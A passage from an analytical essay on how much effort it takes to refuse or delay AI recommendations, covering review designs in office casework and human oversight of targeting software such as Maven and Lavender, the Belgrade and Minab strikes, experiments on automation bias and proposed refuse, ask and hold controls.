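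Somebody could act on the planted mistake, so Hunter and colleagues would let doctors suspend the drills during emergencies and would never run them on live systems that control nuclear weapons. They also worry that staff will grow anxious, start rejecting good advice, or switch to an AI tool that nobody monitors. They have no trial results yet.

Random review checks acceptances without planting anything. A senior colleague draws, say, five of every 100 acceptances and decides each case afresh without seeing the recommendation. At six minutes a case, this takes half an hour of the colleague's time and none of the caseworker's, while written reasons for acceptance would take 45 minutes. If the caseworker wrongly accepted ten of the 100, the sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. After 400 acceptances with the same error rate, the chance is nearly 90%. Reviewing refusals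 at the same rate would make her equally likely to be reviewed whichever answer she gave. The evidence that random review would make people more careful is indirect. It resembles the accountability for accuracy that worked on Skitka's students but did little for the pilots.

### Where the effort is worth spending

Requiring a written reason for every acceptance takes the most time from careful staff, who need the requirement least. A caseworker who spends 40 seconds writing a fresh sentence for each of 90 acceptances spends an hour on them. A colleague who pastes in "agree with recommendation" each time needs under five minutes and looks more productive. Both will tire of the box, as doctors tire of alerts, and the careful caseworker has more reason to stop making the effort. Forcing designs may also help some people more than others. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who enjoy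 demanding thought gave the fully correct answer to 11% of the questions where the AI was wrong when they used these designs, compared with 2% when they saw the suggestion immediately. Among the other participants, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant.

Lost speed is a serious objection when staff have little spare time. The caseworker has 30 minutes to spare in her shift if she accepts all 65 recommendations. Typing for half a minute on each would take 32.5 minutes, so she would miss her target even if she refused none. Managers would have to lower the target, or she would make up the time by reading less of each file.

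The usual reply is to reserve friction for uncertain or high-stakes cases. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) considers policies under which people routinely accept advice when the AI's confidence exceeds a preset level and examine the rest. Suppose ten of 100 recommendations are wrong, and the tool marks 20 as uncertain, including seven of the wrong ones. Asking a 30-second question about only those 20 takes ten minutes, instead of 50 for all 100, and covers seven of the ten errors. If the tool's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the same ten minutes will cover only about two of the ten. Users will see no question on the other eight and may take that as a sign that those cases are safe.

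Targeting by confidence therefore requires knowing how often the tool is wrong at each level of confidence, on cases like those it will be used for. Targeting by stakes is easier, because an office usually knows beforehand that detaining someone matters more than sending a reminder letter. With either approach, slowing staff down improves decisions only if they can do better than the tool on the cases affected, so the office also needs to know whether they can.

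*Adjust for Trust* (2025) instead adapts to the user, for example by offering supporting explanations only when the person's trust in the AI is low. This requires a continually updated estimate of trust, which is harder to get in an office than in an experiment where researchers can repeatedly ask participants how much they trust the AI.

An organisation can't calculate the error rates from an override log, so it would do well to review a random sample of all decisions for a few months before deciding which cases to slow down.

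## Refusing or delaying recommendations in military targeting systems

On paper, armed forces already require more work to approve a strike than to refuse one. Before an attack, staff confirm that the target is military, estimate the harm to civilians and often consult a lawyer, none of which they need to do to leave a target alone. Targeting software can now do much of the preparation for a strike, which makes approval quicker but doesn't make it easier to argue that the target is wrong.

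### From a detection to a strike in Maven

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how people use it. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite or drone video. When a user selects one, the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and ranks them by criteria such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

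Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated Maven at a Palantir conference in March 2026. According to the transcript in Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, he described moving a detection into the targeting workflow with a "left click, right click, left click". The detection then moves across a board whose columns represent different decisions. Stanley said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and that the whole sequence took hours.

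No public source shows how a user rejects a target in Maven. Flecto lists the board's columns as deliberate, dynamic, in execution and complete, with none for rejected targets. Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a brochure for its target-management software, doesn't describe a reject step either. The working software may well have one, but outsiders can't compare the number of clicks it takes with the three in the demonstration.

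The brochure describes features that could slow a strike. Clients can require extra approvals for sensitive targets, and the software can show nearby sites that are on a no-strike list and warn that intelligence is getting old. It also records changes to each target, so it would presumably record a rejection, with or without a reason.

Some targeting systems automate the steps after approval. Rozouvan explains in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, that once a person approves a target, the software can connect the sensor that found it to the weapon that will hit it. In one example, the software sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to release the missile. Palantir's head of UK defence told Janes that each military decides, within the law, how much to automate.

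In that example, doing nothing amounts to a refusal, unlike with the veto windows described earlier. The pilot can also refuse by not firing, but presumably sees less of the evidence than the person who approved the target.

CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, or more than one every 86 seconds. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* gives a total of 13,000 targets over the 38-day air campaign, or about 340 a day. These averages don't show how long anyone spent on a decision, because many people worked at once and had probably prepared many of the first day's targets in advance.

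In 2024, the US Army publicised a goal of having 20 soldiers make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, a critical essay on Maven, calculates that this would give each soldier 72 seconds per decision. The goal was for exercises, and there is no public evidence that staff worked at that pace against Iran.

### Who has to make the case

Shereshevsky (2026) points out in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the law of war permits attacks on military targets but never requires them. Orders may still put pressure on an officer to attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be. The United States has not joined the protocol, but a 2023 revision of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual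 told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

American targeting procedure turns these duties into stages. Staff validate a target by checking that striking it would be lawful and would serve the commander's objectives. They compare it with a list of protected sites, such as hospitals and schools, and estimate the *collateral damage*, or harm to civilians and their property. A more senior commander decides when the estimate is high, and a military lawyer gives advice. Intelligence officials quoted in USINFO's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999) said that during the Kosovo war they had often dropped targets or changed the aim point because of collateral damage.

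In effect, these stages require people to justify accepting a recommendation to strike. Those who want to strike a building because they think it is a barracks have to show that it is one, so an officer who doubts them doesn't have to prove that it is a school.

The burden of justification can shift when an officer receives a case for a strike that is already prepared. Air Force Times reports that Maven uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. *Kill Chain* argues that the language model matters less than older image-recognition and data-combining software. On either account, the officer receives a completed file. The rules still require the attacker to justify the strike, but the file appears to contain that justification, and an officer who refuses may have to explain what is wrong with it.

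This problem is older than AI. On 7 May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency. According to *Kill Chain*, CIA analysts had the agency's street address but no coordinates, estimated the location from three outdated maps, and chose a building 440 metres from the right one. Each later review relied on the one before, so the file seemed to have passed several independent checks.

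The New York Times reported that one analyst examined maps and satellite photographs, sensed that something was wrong, and called an officer at a NATO command in Naples three days before the bombing. A Pentagon spokesman said that the analyst had not warned of an embassy and had called the building an appropriate target but "maybe not the best target". *Kill Chain* also describes a call on the night of the strike in which an analyst, asked about collateral damage, could not state a specific concern.

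Like the nurse whose patient just looks ill, the analyst had a sound suspicion but no proof. If the attacker has to verify the target, the analyst's doubt should have been enough to get the address checked again. But the strike went ahead because he couldn't make a case against it. In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, Tenet (1999), then director of the CIA, told Congress that the agency would not use time pressure as an excuse.

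Software makes it much quicker to build a target file, but checking one may take as long as before. Suppose 20 people each work a 12-hour shift, for a total of 240 hours. Building a file by hand takes four hours, and checking it against independent evidence takes two. Software cuts the building time to four minutes.

| How the staff work | Files built | Files checked | Files left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
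| By hand, checking everything | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| With software, checking everything | 116 | 116 | 0 |
| With software, building 1,000 files | 1,000 | 87 | 913 |

The software nearly triples the number of files that the staff can build and check properly. If their commander wants 1,000 files, they can properly check fewer than one in ten. Maven may make it quick to validate the labels that AI puts on images, as CSIS writes, but confirming that a box contains a lorry takes much less work than establishing whose lorry it is.

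A strike on the first day of the Iran war hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 175 people. According to *Kill Chain*, an American intelligence database listed the building as military and nobody had updated the entry since at least 2013, although a wall now separated it from the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound. The school appeared on Google Maps and in Iranian business listings. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials blamed people for the error.

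It is not publicly known whether anyone doubted the target before the strike. A reviewer who read only the file would have had little reason to refuse the target, however easy it was to do so. Displaying the date when someone last confirmed the building's use might have given the reviewer a reason.

### Two experiments with military participants

The main experimental study of targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. In its two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of a real targeting tool. Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might be harmed. This is the opposite of the automation bias that critics of these systems usually fear. The gap in approval disappeared when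 participants received more detailed information.

The researchers call this algorithm aversion. Shereshevsky adds that they found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. The published summaries report how willing people were to approve strikes, but not how often approval was the right decision. They therefore can't show whether the reluctance was sensible, or whether removing it by providing extra detail was an improvement.

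The other experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. Some of the advice was deliberately wrong, so the experiment could separate responses to good advice from responses to bad advice.

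West Point cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. For only the rounds with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the source had been thoroughly tested. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so West Point's training may not explain the whole difference.

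Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer, leaving nothing to change. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 easier rounds should have included advice. The percentages cover 516, nearly all of them. The researchers also note that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the software.

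Rejecting a machine's output can mean deciding to fire. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. Software that makes every override difficult would discourage both mistaken decisions to fire and sound decisions not to.

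Neither experiment appears to have tested whether the effort of refusing affects decisions. Kahn and colleagues let every participant confirm or revise an answer on the same screen. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* and Shereshevsky's account describe changes to the source, the expected civilian harm and the amount of information, but not to the work needed to refuse. The West Point participants also had to decide before seeing the advice, whereas a Maven user starts from a detection the software has already made. Both experiments are therefore weak evidence of what an officer would do if approving took three clicks and refusing took an hour of research.

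Distrust may not lead to refusal. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, argues that officers may approve such technologies without trusting them. The Australian Army Research Centre ran realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and found that people may not always take a tool's information into account. Someone who ignores the tool may look independent when it is wrong, but they will also ignore its correct information.

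### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Lavender, a program the Israeli military used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The report, discussed in Sharma's *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* (2024), drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The sources said reviewers often checked little more than whether the target was a man, although they knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases.

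The Israeli military denied this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to verify each target independently. According to an article in *JUSTICE*, the magazine of an international association of Jewish lawyers, standing procedures require steps to confirm that a target is military and to limit harm to civilians, and only a commander can make the final decision to use force. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports that decisions took seconds were probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute how the military used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders would accept.

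*Black Box Warfare* repeats the report of 20-second approvals in its background section. A commenter on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, wondered whether the participants had behaved differently because researchers were watching. They may have, but the experiments and the reports could also both be right, because a soldier who dislikes relying on software may still approve its targets quickly if a commander has ordered it.

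Some of the claims about procedure are also compatible. Staff under pressure can skip verification that written rules require, and 20 seconds might be enough for a final signature if other people had already spent hours on the case. To check, investigators would need the time stamps, the share of names that reviewers rejected, and a record of what the reviewers looked at. None of these is public, and neither side has disclosed how long it took to reject a name.

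If the reports are accurate, somebody chose to save time with such quick reviews, since the number of targets alone would not have forced them. Lavender reportedly marked about 37,000 people. Twenty officers working twelve-hour shifts would need about 26 shifts to spend ten minutes on each person, compared with less than one shift at 20 seconds each.

AFCEA, an association for military communications, quotes a legal scholar who describes Gospel, another Israeli system, as a tool whose recommendations commanders "may choose to disregard". As with the Home Office's IPIC, that permission doesn't show how much work refusing takes or what happens afterwards to people who refuse.

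### Refusing, asking and waiting

An officer who is unsure about a target can refuse it, ask for more information, or put it aside for now. All three prevent an immediate strike, but they have different consequences.

| Response | Time and staff work | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A moment if no reason is needed, or hours if the officer has to build a counter-case | A real target survives |
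| Ask for information | Analysts look again, and a drone may have to leave another task | The target moves before the answer comes |
| Delay | Little at first, but somebody has to return to the file and recheck it | The aircraft runs low on fuel, or the intelligence goes out of date |

Whether delaying and refusing are separate choices depends on the time available. The Cove, a professional-development site for the Australian Army, published a scenario in which an officer has 90 seconds to authorise a strike and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. Before the 90 seconds are up, the officer radios a question to a partner force's intelligence staff. If they took two minutes to answer, asking would have the same result as refusing.

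Suppose an officer thinks there is a 20% chance that a building is civilian. Striking a civilian building carries a loss of 100. A reliable check takes ten minutes, and a real target has a 25% chance of escaping in that time. The table gives the expected loss from each response.

| Loss if a real target escapes | Strike now | Refuse | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (a supply store) | 20 | 8 | 2 |
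| 100 (a rocket crew preparing to fire) | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 200 (the same crew aiming at a crowded base) | 20 | 160 | 40 |

Checking is clearly the best option for the supply store, but it is worse than striking at once for the most dangerous target. An interface that offers only "approve" and "reject" leaves out the best option in the first case. These calculations compare only the consequences, and the legal duty to take feasible precautions applies whatever the result.

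Staff can sometimes carry out checks during time that would pass anyway. In the demonstration, the software's top choice of weapon was four minutes and 23 seconds from the target, according to Flecto. Staff could use those minutes to answer the officer's question, provided the crew could still call off the strike when the answer arrived.

Refusing or delaying a strike also loses less if the intended target was never there. *Kill Chain* recounts that Marc Garlasco, who led the Pentagon's high-value targeting during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders, none of which killed its intended target. An officer who had refused all 50 would have appeared to let 50 leaders escape, even though carrying out the strikes killed none of them.

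John Fyfe, an American officer, studied the same invasion, and his findings suggest that delay can prevent mistakes. British officers led some of the shifts in the allied air operations centre, worked under tighter rules, and reconsidered the risks before approving strikes. According to *Kill Chain*, Fyfe found no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage on those shifts. This is weak evidence that the delay prevented them, because such incidents are rare and nobody assigned targets to shifts at random.

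An officer who delays a strike also has to consider the personal consequences. If the target then kills soldiers, everybody in the headquarters will know who delayed the strike, whereas people far away bear most of the harm from a mistaken one. The threshold formula predicts that extra work will deter the most refusals under these conditions. Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer who supports Special Operations Command, argues in *The Triage Trap* that no interface can protect judgement if commanders reward speed and punish hesitation.

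An officer may refuse a target even when its file contains no mistakes. Armed forces often leave lawful targets alone for moral or practical reasons, or because they can't attack them all. Shereshevsky worries that software will erode this restraint. A traditional process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, he writes, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. If the interface offered only a list of errors as reasons for refusal, an officer couldn't record that a target was lawful but not worth attacking.

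### What published rules require

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The interface must be understandable to trained operators, give them clear feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

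Those requirements cover autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive doesn't extend to software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. It therefore doesn't cover Maven's recommendations, though it may cover a weapon that Maven directs. Even for weapons, a clear way to switch off a function is different from a quick way to refuse one target.

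The gap apparently remained in mid-2026. In June, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In July, Tan was still calling for the Pentagon to update its definitions (2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). That month DiNapoli, a serving army major, argued in a law article for meaningful human control of the Pentagon's AI (2026, *The End of the Loop*).

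Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision-support tools. They want a named person to be accountable for each engagement and operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. They also propose legal reviews of the software and logs that auditors can read. These changes would add work to approving a strike, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways don't call for comparing that work with the work of refusing one. Having to answer for strikes would give the accountable person a reason to be careful, but much of that reason could disappear if she also had to explain every refusal to a commander who wanted more targets.

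International rules are more general. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, isn't legally binding. It calls for training that helps personnel understand the limits of military AI and reduces the risk of automation bias. A draft text from UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 likewise called for measures to detect, correct or reduce automation bias. Neither limits how much harder it can be to refuse a recommendation than to accept one. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

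### What a workable refusal path would contain

Talbert's design rule is that challenging a target should be as easy as accepting it, because officers will tend to approve by default if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one. The screen would need "reject", "ask" and "hold" next to "approve", each taking one action. Officers should be able to refuse without giving a reason on the spot, because an officer with 90 seconds to decide can't spend 60 of them typing. Staff could record the reason after the shift, when it would still help them find faults in the software.

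A "hold" button has to stop the file from moving to the next column, and the strike should not go ahead if the time runs out. An "ask" button has to send a named analyst the question, the evidence and the date of each source. Otherwise the question could sit unread, like a doctor's "defer to pharmacist". Anyone who works on a file should be able to place a short hold, including an analyst with a vague suspicion like the one in 1999. This would cause some false alarms and let some real targets escape.

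Once an officer has refused a target, the software should propose it again only if there is new information. If it can propose the same building every hour to whoever is on duty, one tired officer's approval is enough to undo every earlier refusal. A repeat proposal should therefore show the earlier refusal and what has changed since. The next officer should still be free to approve the target, since the first officer's objection might be mistaken.

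Talbert would also require whoever authorises a strike to write one sentence on why the target meets the criteria at that moment. The decision to strike would then once again need justifying, as targeting procedure already requires. The software shouldn't draft the sentence, because the officer would then only have to accept it. Talbert acknowledges that people may write the sentence without thinking. Talbert would also relax such safeguards in missile defence, where crews may have seconds to act.

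Talbert also proposes separating the person who finds a target from the person who approves it, and hiding the AI's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement. Separating the roles takes more staff, and the second person adds little if both rely on the same file. Talbert warns that if the software displays one "best" target and filters out other explanations of the evidence, even a perfect reject button leaves the officer without an alternative to consider. He would require systems to show competing hypotheses and uncertainty in some decisions, even if that takes longer.

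The US Army could test a refusal path in Scarlet Dragon, the series of exercises in which it developed its use of Maven. The organisers know which targets in an exercise are real, so they could plant files that give outdated addresses or omit schools. They could randomly assign officers to two groups, one that can refuse a target with one click and one that must write a counter-case, while keeping the evidence, time limit and approval steps the same. Counting the false targets each group approved and the real ones it refused would show whether the extra work stopped bad refusals or good ones.
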